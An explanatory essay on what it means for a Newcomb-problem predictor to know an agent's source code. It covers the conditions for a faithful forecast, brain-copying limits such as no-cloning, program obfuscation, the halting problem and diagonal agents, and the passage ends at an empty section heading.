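# Predicting an Agent from Its Source Code: Access, Faithful Simulation and Unaltered Copies

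## What does it mean for a predictor to know an agent's source code?

Decision theory studies what an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Several of its best-known problems include a predictor, a person or machine that forecasts the agent's choice and then acts on the forecast. Internet forum posts usually call this predictor Omega. To explain how the forecast could be accurate, authors often suppose that the predictor has the agent's source code, meaning the full specification of the procedure that turns the agent's inputs and stored state into an action. In programming, source code is the text a programmer writes, but writers on decision theory also apply the term to people, for whom the nearest equivalent would be a complete description of how their brains produce choices.

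When we suppose that a predictor knows an agent's source code, we also assume that the predictor has read the code correctly, that its simulation of the agent gives the same result as the code itself would, and that the agent that finally acts is running the code the predictor read.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

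| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's original problem, both boxes were opaque. Later authors made one transparent because that version is easier to explain, and *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes that this does not change the structure of the problem.

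Nozick restated the problem in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that Gardner let him use to answer readers' letters. He suggests imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains before forecasting. Early discussion of the problem therefore already included something like access to source code, though Nozick also allows that the predictor might be God. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favored one box and 37 favored both. Most of the rest objected that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent.

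### A program in front of the boxes

The role of the code is easier to see if we replace the person with a program, A. Given input x, A returns the action A(x), where x includes what the program observes and what it has stored. Wei Dai's 2009 forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* uses much the same setup, with source code S, a single string X for all memories and sensory data, and an output Y.

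The order of events matters. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells it out for human participants, who pass through an examination room and later, once the boxes are full or empty for good, sit in a deliberation room with as much time as they need. For a program the sequence becomes:

1. The predictor examines A, along with whatever A has stored.
2. The predictor forecasts what A will return.
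3. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and otherwise leaves the box empty. Nobody can change the contents afterwards.
4. Someone runs A, which returns "one box" or "two boxes".

Nothing that happens at step 4 can alter step 3. But the code already exists at step 1 and determines what happens at step 4, so the predictor can work from the code without seeing into the future.

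Here is a program that could face the problem:

```
def A(trust, notice):
    if notice == "a predictor filled the opaque box" and trust >= 90:
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "two boxes"
```

The five lines are the source code. The number `trust` is stored state, such as the percentage of the predictor's past forecasts that the program has recorded as correct. The text in `notice` is what the program observes. If `trust` is 99, the program one-boxes when it reads that a predictor filled the box and two-boxes on any other notice. That mapping from observations to actions is the program's policy. A single action is the program's output on one occasion, which is one entry in the policy.

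Neither the five lines of code nor the policy determines the other. The same five lines with `trust` at 50 have a different policy, which is to two-box whatever the notice. Different source code can also have the same policy. For example, a two-row table that pairs notices with answers would behave exactly like A with `trust` at 99, without comparing any numbers. In Newcomb's problem the predictor needs only one entry of the policy, which it can get from the code. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make a related point in *Functional Decision Theory* when they defend the problem as fair. The predictor fills the box according to the decision it expects, however the agent arrives at that decision.

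An agent's source code also differs from anything the agent might say about itself. Some of Gardner's correspondents hoped to settle on one box while the predictor was still gathering information, then switch to both at the last minute. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor. A program illustrates his reply. A programmer can write one line that returns "one box" when somebody asks about the program's plans and another that returns "two boxes" when it has to choose, but a predictor with the source code can read both lines.

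### Prediction without any code

A predictor can do fairly well at Newcomb's problem without seeing any code. Neal describes one that puts each participant in a category, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and predicts, roughly speaking, the choice that people in that category have made more often in the past. The same method would work on programs. If nine in ten programs from a certain workshop have one-boxed, a predictor can forecast that the next one will too, without reading its code.

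Both kinds of predictor have an accuracy, R, which is the probability that the forecast matches the agent's choice, given that choice. R is conditional on the choice because a predictor can have high overall accuracy without being able to tell one-boxers from two-boxers. If 95% of agents one-box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right 95% of the time overall but wrong about every two-boxer. Neal therefore requires R to be the same for agents who take one box and agents who take two.

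The methods differ in how the forecast responds to the individual. If the workshop rewrites its latest program to two-box, a forecast from the code changes, but a forecast from the workshop's record does not. When a forecast relies on a category, the agent may also be able to work out the prediction before choosing. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Because the contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Neal concludes that she is no longer facing Newcomb's problem, because she learns nothing new about the box from her choice.

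Neal thinks that category-based prediction could be accurate enough today to make the problem real, but that an accuracy like 0.9999 would require simulating a participant's thoughts in detail, because a choice might depend on whether some memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) goes further, arguing that a simulation able to predict a person's choice reliably would have to be detailed enough to be another copy of that person. It is doubtful that anyone could make such a copy of a brain. Both arguments concern people, and they do not apply to every program. Anyone who can read the five lines above and knows the stored number can predict the output with a moment's thought and no further simulation.

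### The conditions for a correct forecast

Let A be the code that the predictor examined, A′ the code that runs at step 4, x the input that A′ receives then (including its stored state), and p the forecast. The claim that a predictor knows what an agent will do because it has the agent's source code rests on these conditions:

- **Understanding condition.** The predictor obtained A and interpreted it correctly.
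- **Fidelity condition.** The simulation returns the action that A would return on the input the real agent will receive: p = A(x).
- **Copy condition.** The code that acts is the code that the predictor examined, unaltered in any way that affects the choice: A′(x) = A(x).

If the program is deterministic, its choice is guaranteed to match the prediction p. The choice is A′(x), which equals A(x) by the copy condition, and A(x) equals p by the fidelity condition. The program has to be deterministic so that A(x) is a single action. A program that tosses a fair coin has no such action, and Nozick dealt with this case by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. Because the box is opaque, the program cannot see its contents, so the input x does not depend on p and the predictor can fix the input to its simulation before it knows p.

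The understanding condition does not appear in that chain of equalities, which may look odd. It is needed one step earlier, as the predictor's reason to expect that p = A(x). A predictor that has misread the code may still get the right output, but only by luck. The examples below show each condition failing while the others hold, with `trust` at 99 and the notice saying that a predictor filled the box:

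- Understanding fails: the predictor misreads `>= 90` as `> 90`, and its simulation returns "one box" anyway.
- Fidelity fails: the predictor reads the code correctly but simulates it with `trust` at 50, forecasts two-boxing, and the program one-boxes and gets nothing.
- Copy fails: after the examination an engineer changes 90 to 100, and the program two-boxes in front of a full box and collects $1,001,000.

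The misreading in the first example is harmless only because of the number stored in `trust`. If that number had been exactly 90, the simulation would have returned "two boxes" while the program returned "one box", so the predictor would have simulated the program unfaithfully as well as misunderstood it.

The simulation does not have to resemble the agent in the text of its code or in its hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but give the same sum if both work. If the model is imperfect or the agent is not deterministic, they argue, the connection between forecast and choice weakens but does not disappear, just as one calculator's answer remains good evidence about the other's even though either might malfunction. The conditions are sufficient for a correct forecast but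 not necessary, since a predictor that relies on categories meets none of them and may still be right more often than not.

### Two readings of "unaltered copy"

The copy condition compares the predictor's file with the program that runs. But "unaltered copy" can also refer to the agent's own listing of its source code, which is then compared with the code the agent actually runs. Many discussions give the agent such a listing. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* the agent has access to its own source code from the outset. Yudkowsky and Soares give their agent a model of the world with a variable for the output of its own decision procedure, and they cite a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to build data structures containing accurate representations of themselves. A program can therefore hold a complete listing of itself without an infinite series of listings within listings.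 *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, raises a problem with such self-knowledge, because an ideal reasoner that knew its own source code should also know its own action before it had finished choosing.

The program's listing and the predictor's file can each be wrong while the other is right. Suppose the engineer who changed 90 to 100 also updates the listing but doesn't tell the predictor. The listing is then accurate, but the predictor's file is out of date. Now suppose nobody changes the program, but its listing shows 100 by mistake. The predictor has the true code and correctly forecasts one-boxing. Anyone who trusted the listing would wrongly conclude that the program will two-box and that the opaque box is empty.

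A faulty listing doesn't affect the five-line program, because that program never reads one. If a program does reason from its listing, the listing is part of the input x, so a predictor has to put the same faulty listing into its simulation to forecast correctly.

### What four decision theories recommend

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* raises the objection that once an agent's code is written, there is no mystery about what the agent will do. Every agent that runs the code places the same bet, and an outsider who knows the code can work out the odds, so what is the philosophical problem? *Towards a New Decision Theory* replies that telling an agent to run its code does not settle how it should choose, since the question is what that code should be. Four theories answer that question differently.

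Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. At step 4 the opaque box is already full or already empty. If q is the probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any q, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent chooses it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who one-boxes can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one who two-boxes can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, as it does whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

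Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, including inside the predictor's model. The forecast and the act then vary together, so the agent one-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no settled method for working out what would follow if a function returned a value other than the one it actually returns.

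Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's post, recommends the policy judged best before the agent takes its observations into account. The agent looks for every place in the world where something runs its code or a logical equivalent. In Newcomb's problem, that happens in the predictor's simulation and in the real run. Returning "one box" in both yields $1,000,000 and returning "two boxes" in both yields $1,000, so UDT one-boxes. FDT is closely related, and it also ranks policies instead of single acts in the formalization that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

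How the predictor gets its accuracy matters more in some of these theories than in others. EDT's verdict depends only on R, whatever its source, so long as nothing else the agent knows changes it. In FDT, the source matters. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the predictor with a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The lesion does not compute anything about the agent's decision, so an FDT agent treats the correlation as merely statistical and smokes. A predictor that relies on blood pressure and education seems rather like the lesion in this respect, so FDT's argument for one-boxing seems much weaker there. Even CDT's verdict may depend on the method. Neal argues that if the predictor simulates participants so well that they cannot tell whether they are the simulation, a choice may cause the predictor to fill the box, and CDT can then recommend taking only one.

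## Can the code of a person or a machine be obtained?

A predictor has to obtain an agent's code before interpreting it. For a program on an ordinary computer, this usually means copying files. A person has no such files, so the predictor would have to measure the person's brain. Nobody knows whether a measurement could be detailed enough without harming the person or changing their later thoughts.

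### What the predictor would have to measure

In Neal's account of predicting someone from their brain, the predictor measures the participant's brain and body in great detail while they are in the examination room. It then simulates their deliberation faster than real time and fills the boxes before they start to deliberate. The two rooms must be isolated from the outside world, and the predictor must know what is in them, because anything the participant sees or touches there could affect their thoughts.

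Classical physics sets no limit on how precisely a person's physical state can be measured. If the world were classical, a predictor could in principle record the position and velocity of every molecule without disturbing the person, then use deterministic laws to calculate what happens next. The recorded numbers and the laws together would count as the person's source code, although nobody could read them the way they could read a five-line program.

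Quantum physics limits how fully a system's state can be read or copied. The simplest quantum system is a qubit, whose state is written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The numbers α and β fix the probabilities of the two possible measurement results, 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit gives one result and destroys the remaining information about α and β. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, relies on a related result called the no-cloning theorem. Under this theorem, no physical procedure can turn one system in an arbitrary, unknown quantum state into two systems in that state.

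The proof is short. Suppose a copying machine works on the two basic states, so that it turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that the machine's output for a combination of the two states is the same combination of the two outputs. If we give it α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it produces:

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

But two genuine copies would be:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

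These can match only if α or β is zero, so the machine can copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ but not any combination of them.

The theorem applies only to unknown states. Someone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare it again. Quantum teleportation recreates an unknown state somewhere else, but it destroys the original. A predictor who could teleport a participant's exact state into a laboratory would have a perfect replica, but the original participant would no longer be there to choose between the boxes.

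No-cloning is a separate obstacle from the randomness of quantum measurements. Despite that randomness, a predictor that knew the quantum state of someone's brain could calculate how likely that person was to take one box. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* counts a system as predictable if an outsider could get accurate probabilities like this without destroying the system. But an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly, so the predictor may never learn enough to start the calculation.

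### Do choices depend on such small details?

The no-cloning theorem rules out a perfect copy of a brain, but a predictor may not need one. Thought might depend only on coarse features of the brain, such as how strongly its neurons are connected, and a predictor might be able to measure those accurately without disturbing the brain much. Neal calls this an empirical question whose answer nobody currently knows.

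*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* explains how a much smaller detail could affect a person's decision. Whether a neuron fires usually depends on the opening and closing of its sodium channels, which neuroscientists model as a random process. An electron might absorb a single photon, shifting a few molecules near one channel. This could make the neuron fire and set off others, until the person decides differently. Nobody knows whether this ever happens. The philosopher Mark Balaguer asked neuroscientists whether the apparent randomness in neurons comes from quantum events or from ordinary molecular motion that nobody has tracked. Christof Koch replied that they did not know, and Sebastian Seung thought it was more a question for physicists. These replies are more than a decade old, but Neal still treats the question as open in 2026.

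Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a simulated person very similar to the participant, though he describes this guess as only somewhat informed. He expects the simulation would still have a significant chance of choosing differently than some participants would, because their decisions depend on fine details of memory or on the exact timing of their reactions. If he is right, a predictor could be wrong about some people even with a very good approximation to everyone's code.

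Brain scans have been much less informative than that. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* discusses an experiment in which Soon and colleagues used scans to predict, at least four seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60% of the time. Aaronson once wrote a program that guessed whether a user would next type G or H, using only patterns in the user's earlier typing, and it was right about 70% of the time. These results show that a predictor can beat chance without anything like a person's code, but they don't show that typing records are better than scans, because the tasks were different.

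### Does a reliable predictor need a copy of the person?

In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a 2006 blog post, Aaronson argues that forecasting a single choice, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem must, is no easier than copying a whole mind. He calls the task "you-complete", borrowing a term from computer science. A problem is complete for a class of problems if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class.

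Aaronson starts from the fact that people can base their choice on anything they like. He imagines a participant who resents the predictor and is reminded of a patronizing summer camp counselor who once told him off for hiding candy bars. The participant counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To forecast this, the predictor would have to know about the camp and that the memory would surface at that moment. Any other memory or feeling could have decided the choice instead. Aaronson concludes that a predictor who can reliably forecast the choice can forecast everything else about the person. He then defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior, so by this definition the predictor has a copy of you.

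The last step is true by definition, as Aaronson acknowledged when a commenter, Wolfgang, questioned it. The disagreement is about the earlier claim that forecasting one choice requires being able to forecast everything else. Wolfgang suggested that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the participant could make the decision depend on any other part. Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, objected that people have limited computing power and can't base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then clarified that the predictor needs to predict only the choice and whatever might affect it, and that it must contain a copy of the person at least at the moment of choosing.

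This version is more plausible, but it requires much less of the predictor in ordinary cases. Someone who settled on two-boxing years ago and never reconsiders may be predictable from a short conversation. Wolfgang made a similar point when he joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a participant knew and accepted it. The argument works best against a predictor that claims to be right about nearly everyone, including people who count letters.

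Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor must have a copy of the person, and the philosopher David Lewis had argued the converse in 1979, that a copy would make a reliable predictor. In a passage that Neal quotes, Lewis proposes putting a replica of a person in a replica of the person's situation and watching what it does. He thought that an atom-for-atom, flesh-and-blood duplicate would do well. The predictor wouldn't have to understand how the replica worked, just as people can run a program without reading it. But the no-cloning theorem applies to flesh and blood too, so a duplicate could have the same kinds of atoms in nearly the same places without having the same quantum state. Whether it would make the same choice depends on how fine the details that affect the choice are.

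### How well can a predictor do without the code?

Some philosophers have doubted that anyone could face Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything that people naturally take the problem to specify. Arif Ahmed called the problem science fiction in 2014, even when the predictor is right only 90% of the time. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez challenged defenders of the problem to describe a case in full and explain why a rational participant would believe the predictor is accurate.

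Neal, who quotes all three, answers the challenge by not requiring near-perfect accuracy. A moderately good predictor is enough for EDT and CDT to give different recommendations, and he thinks sorting people into categories would produce one with today's technology.

The simplest method, forecasting the majority choice in each category, gives uneven results. Here is one of Neal's examples, scaled to 100 people:

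| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (80 people) | 4 | 76 |
| Category 2 (20 people) | 11 | 9 |

Most people in category 1 take two boxes, and most in category 2 take one. A predictor that forecasts each category's majority choice is right for 11 of the 15 one-boxers (73%) and 76 of the 85 two-boxers (89%). Neal makes the two accuracies equal by having the predictor randomize. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in category 2 and, with probability 0.139, for each person in category 1, which makes it about 77% accurate for both groups. With these categories, no other probabilities give a higher equal accuracy.

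Better categories would allow higher accuracy. Suppose that 10% of people belong to a category in which 40% take one box, and that everyone else takes both. The predictor can then reach 94% accuracy. Every one-boxer is in the small category, so the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94% of that category, even though most of its members take both boxes.

The predictor also needs to know how often people in each category one-box, and it can't find out by asking them, since people often act differently when real money is involved. Neal proposes deceiving a sample of people. The predictor tells them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a certain accuracy, perhaps bribes others to testify that earlier forecasts were correct, and records their choices. If the predictor can't achieve the claimed accuracy given those choices, it claims a lower figure to new people, and repeats this until it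 can achieve the accuracy it claims. It can then tell later participants the truth. Neal admits that practical, ethical and financial obstacles make it unlikely that anyone will do this.

A little evidence suggests that categories could work. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their answers to several dozen earlier questions. No such program existed, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal cautions that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to find it.

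Even if a predictor's overall accuracy is known, participants may have reason to think it is less accurate for them. Neal calculates an example in which people fall into two categories and the predictor's overall accuracy is 70%. Someone who knows they are in the smaller category, which contains 20% of the population, should expect the predictor to be only 63% accurate for them, if they start with no idea how common one-boxing is in either category. Someone who doesn't know their category should expect 70%. A predictor can therefore preserve the problem by keeping its categories secret, although participants will always know things about themselves that the predictor does not.

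Neal's scheme is a good answer to Ahmed, who rejected even a 90% accurate predictor as science fiction, but a weaker one to Mackie, who had a highly accurate predictor in mind. Neal also explains why adding categories eventually stops helping. Twenty yes-or-no attributes already produce more than a million categories. Statistical shortcuts can handle that many, but if the attributes include the strength of individual synapses, each participant differs greatly from everyone the predictor has seen before. The predictor can then learn little from earlier participants' choices and has to work out what this person will do from knowledge of how brains operate. At that point it is simulating the participant and faces all the measurement difficulties that simulation involves.

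### Copying a machine

Most of these difficulties disappear for programs. Neal points out that engineers design digital computers so that their state can be copied, despite the quantum physics of the hardware. A memory cell stores 0 or 1 as one of two clearly different physical conditions, and reading it doesn't require knowing the quantum state of every electron. If the agent's surroundings are artificial too, with no video feed from outside, a predictor can run a duplicate in the same surroundings on a faster computer and get a perfect prediction before the original starts to deliberate. Neal adds that this differs from the standard problem, which is about how humans should choose, and that the right choice for an AI may not be the same.

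It may be possible to build machines that resist copying. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes research on quantum copy-protection, which aims to produce a quantum state that people can use to run a program but can't feasibly use to make more working copies. This had succeeded in at least a few special cases by 2013. Ordinary computers have no such protection, although their owners can keep the files secret.

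A predictor that copies a machine needs more than the text of its program. Here is a second program that could face the boxes:

```
def B():
    if w * trust > t:
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "two boxes"
```

The text does not say what `w`, `trust` and `t` are. Suppose that `w` is a weight, a number that the program acquired in training, that `trust` is in its memory, and that `t` is a setting chosen by whoever operates it. A change to any of them can change the choice:

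| Weight `w` | Memory `trust` | Setting `t` | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 50 | one box |
| 0.5 | 99 | 50 | two boxes |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | two boxes |
| 1 | 99 | 100 | two boxes |

A large language model has the same three ingredients on a much bigger scale. Its program text can be fairly short, but it has billions of weights, which hold most of what it has learned. Its memory includes the conversation so far and any notes it has saved. Its configuration includes the operator's standing instructions and the settings that control how randomly it picks words. Someone who copied only the program text would know how the model multiplies its numbers but could not predict what it would say.

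In decision theory, an agent's source code includes its weights and settings, even if programmers keep them in separate files. Memory is stored state, and it can change between the examination and the choice. If `trust` is 99 when the predictor copies B, and B then records a run of failed predictions that lowers it to 40, the copy has the right code but outdated memory. The predictor must either copy the memory after its last change or work out what the change will be.

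### Inferring a program from what it does

A predictor without the files may have no hope of reconstructing the program from its answers, even if the machine is small. Alan Turing made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to the claim that people can't be machines because no laws determine their behavior. He argued that failing to observe such laws doesn't show that there are none. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Anyone with a copy of the program could get that reply by running it, but trying every number at two seconds each would take more than 500 million years.

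Turing offered this as a challenge and did not prove it impossible. Many programs are much easier to work out. Someone who could vary what B has in memory and watch its choices would soon guess that it one-boxes when `trust` is high enough. But this would still be a guess about inputs that nobody has tried. In a discussion of uncertainty, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* mentions a program with a bug that appears only when the user enters 3456. Someone could test thousands of other numbers without seeing the bug, but could find the line responsible by reading the source code.

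The same essay considers an ideal reasoner that starts with every possible program and gives shorter ones a higher probability, proportional to 2⁻ⁿ for a program n bits long. It would find the right probabilities almost as fast as the available information allows. But it would still have to learn them from observations, while a predictor with the files has the program from the start. This matters in Newcomb's problem because the agent may never have faced the boxes before. If a program behaves differently only when it reads that a predictor has filled the opaque box, its answers to other questions may not help predict what it will do then.

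## Does having the code suffice to predict what the agent will do?

A predictor that has copied a program, along with its weights, settings and memory, still has to predict what the program will do. It can read the code and work out what it does, run it and look at the output, or prove a theorem about the output. Which method is suitable depends on the program, and for some programs no method gives an answer before the predictor has to fill the boxes.

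### Reading, running and proving

The five-line program A one-boxes if its notice mentions a predictor and `trust` is at least 90. Reading A's code is the best way to predict it, because the reader learns the whole policy at once. A predictor that has read the code and knows only that `trust` is between 95 and 99 can still forecast what A will do with any notice. Running A shows what it does with one input at a time, so a predictor that relied on running it would have to try each possible value of `trust`.

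Reading is not much help with this program:

```
def C():
    n = 2026
    for i in range(1000):
        n = (n * n + 1) % 1000003
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "two boxes"
```

C starts with the number 2026. A thousand times, it squares the number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,000,003. Every line is clear, but a reader can't tell whether the last number will be even without doing the arithmetic, which amounts to running the program by hand. A computer can run it in a fraction of a second.

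Proving works best for a program that runs for a long time but follows a simple pattern:

```
def D():
    total = 0
    for i in range(10**12):
        total = total + 2
    if total % 2 == 0:
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "two boxes"
```

At a billion additions a second, D needs about 17 minutes to add 2 a trillion times. A predictor that must fill the boxes within a minute can't wait for that, but it can prove that D one-boxes. The total starts at 0, which is even, and adding 2 keeps it even, so the final total is even.

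Anyone who has run a program to the end can turn the record of the run into a proof of what the program does, with at least one line for each step. Every program that finishes therefore has such a proof, but a proof saves time only if it is much shorter than the run and the predictor can find it quickly.

In *AI cooperation in practice*, the forum user cousin_it describes a program that nobody could ever run to the end of its search. It checks every possible proof up to a size of 3^^^^3, a number with far too many digits to write down. If it finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. Cousin_it had a tentative proof that the answer is 1. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this plausible. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that the program returns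 1. If a short enough proof of it exists, the program will find that proof and return 1, which is the kind of conditional that the theorem requires. (A full argument also has to keep track of the lengths of the proofs.)

People short of time sometimes read code without understanding much of it. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of programs that could read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. Many entrants wrote programs that searched the opponent's code for text that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate", and cooperated only if they found it. Filan thinks this doesn't quite make sense on reflection, though it can be better than nothing when there is little time to compute. A programmer can fool this check by putting the text in a line that never runs.

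### Running code without understanding it

Programmers can make code hard to read on purpose. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first circulated in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues define an obfuscator as an efficient procedure that turns a program into one that behaves the same but is in some sense "unintelligible". In the strictest sense, the new program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone could efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out by giving the original program inputs and looking at the outputs.

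Code can hide part of a program's policy. Suppose that a program one-boxes only if its notice contains a certain password, and that its code stores only a scrambled version of the password, which is infeasible to unscramble. When the program receives a notice, it scrambles the text and compares the result with the stored version. A predictor that knows which notice the program will receive can run the code and forecast its choice correctly. But it can't tell from the code which other notice would have changed that choice. Newcomb's problem requires predicting only the program's response to the notice it receives, so the predictor can succeed without knowing the rest of the policy.

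The main result of Barak and colleagues is that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. Their proof uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, a and b. The first returns b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as input and returns 1 if that program returns b when given a. Someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly never try a, so the first program will seem to always return 0. But anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed the first program to the second and get 1. They thereby learn something from the code that they could not feasibly have learned by trying inputs. Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one.

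This result limits how much a programmer can hide in code, but it doesn't mean that a patient reader can understand any program. The password program's code, for example, doesn't help anyone find the password. The understanding condition is quite weak for a predictor that runs the code. The predictor must interpret the programming language correctly, so that it doesn't mistake `>=` for `>`, but it doesn't need to know why the program does what it does.

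A perfect forecast doesn't always require running the agent. A predictor can be certain that D one-boxes without doing any addition. Aaronson's argument that a reliable predictor must contain a copy of the person therefore can't hold for every agent. It may still hold for people who decide by counting the letters in childhood memories, because they are more like C, with no obvious shortcut to the answer.

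Neal argues that CDT can recommend one-boxing to participants who can't tell whether they are the simulation. The predictor's method also affects this argument. If the predictor proved what D would do without running it, there is no simulated D whose choice could cause the predictor to fill the box.

### No method works for every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can take any program whatever and correctly answer whether it will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. It bears directly on Newcomb's problem, as we can see by taking any program P and building another one around it:

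```
def Q():
    P()
    return "one box"
```

For any program P, we can write an agent Q that runs P, discards the result and then one-boxes. Q one-boxes if and only if P stops. A predictor that could determine whether any given program one-boxes could therefore determine whether any given program stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so no algorithm can be such a predictor.

Rice's theorem generalizes the point to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. One-boxing is a property of this kind, whereas containing the words "one box" is a property of the text, which anyone can check by searching. The entrants in the tournament that Filan recalled were using an easily checked property of the text as a stand-in for a property of behavior that is hard to check.

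These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they don't show that any particular program is unpredictable. A predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right about every program that one-boxes. The difficulty is knowing which forecast is right for a given program. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and one-boxes as soon as it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. To know whether the program ever one-boxes, a predictor would have to know whether Goldbach was right.

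A time limit removes this difficulty. If the program must choose within a billion steps, and takes both boxes when it runs out of time, the predictor can run it for a billion steps and see what it chooses. The predictor doesn't need to know anything about Goldbach's conjecture. The same method works for every program with a known time limit, if the predictor has enough computing time.

Barak and colleagues suggest that obfuscators could be used to prove versions of Rice's theorem for efficient computation. If every program had a perfectly obfuscated version, reading code would never be more useful than trying inputs, even for programs that always finish quickly. Their impossibility result rules out using obfuscators to prove the most general form of such a theorem.

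### An agent that does the opposite

The reasoning behind the halting problem can also be put in terms of an agent and its predictor. Suppose that the agent has the predictor's code, `predict`, and uses it like this:

```
def E():
    if predict(E) == "one box":
        return "two boxes"
    else:
        return "one box"
```

E takes two boxes if `predict(E)` returns "one box" and one box if it returns "two boxes", so the forecast is wrong either way. The predictor could avoid being wrong by never answering, but then E waits forever and the predictor has made no forecast. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

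Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls E's move a diagonal step. He points out that it works against ordinary predictors as well as universal ones, if the agent knows what they do and has enough computing power to simulate them. An agent could use it to keep others from predicting its choices.

However, E does not necessarily benefit from defying the predictor. A predictor that is bound to be wrong about E can still choose which wrong prediction to make. If it predicts two-boxing, it leaves the opaque box empty, and E takes only that box and gets nothing.

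The contradiction depends on one assumption, that E obtains the actual forecast before it chooses. There are two ways to remove it.

One option is to give the predictor more computing time than the agent. Suppose that E must choose within a million steps and takes both boxes if `predict(E)` has not answered by then. The predictor simulates E, which takes more than a million steps. Inside the simulation, E starts running `predict`, runs out of time and takes both boxes. The predictor forecasts two-boxing and is right, because the real E has the same limit and also runs out of time. No much faster predictor can be right about every program with a million-step limit. If `predict(E)` answered in half a million steps, E would have time to do the opposite of what it forecast. A predictor can still be much faster on particular programs, as the proof about D shows.

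The other way is to keep the predictor's code from the agent. The agent can still guess what the code might be and do the opposite of what the guessed code predicts. But the guess is then part of the agent's own code, so the predictor can run it with the rest. Keeping the code secret works only if the agent can't reconstruct it in time. Giving the predictor more computing time doesn't help if the agent has the code and can always wait for the answer.

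An agent that can calculate the forecast is in the same position as one that can see through the opaque box. Its choice can depend on the forecast, so the predictor has to find a forecast that will still be right after the agent has learned it. For E there isn't one. For an agent that two-boxes whatever it learns, forecasting two-boxing works perfectly well. (When each side tries to run the other, there is the further danger that neither will finish.)

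### Agent simulates predictor

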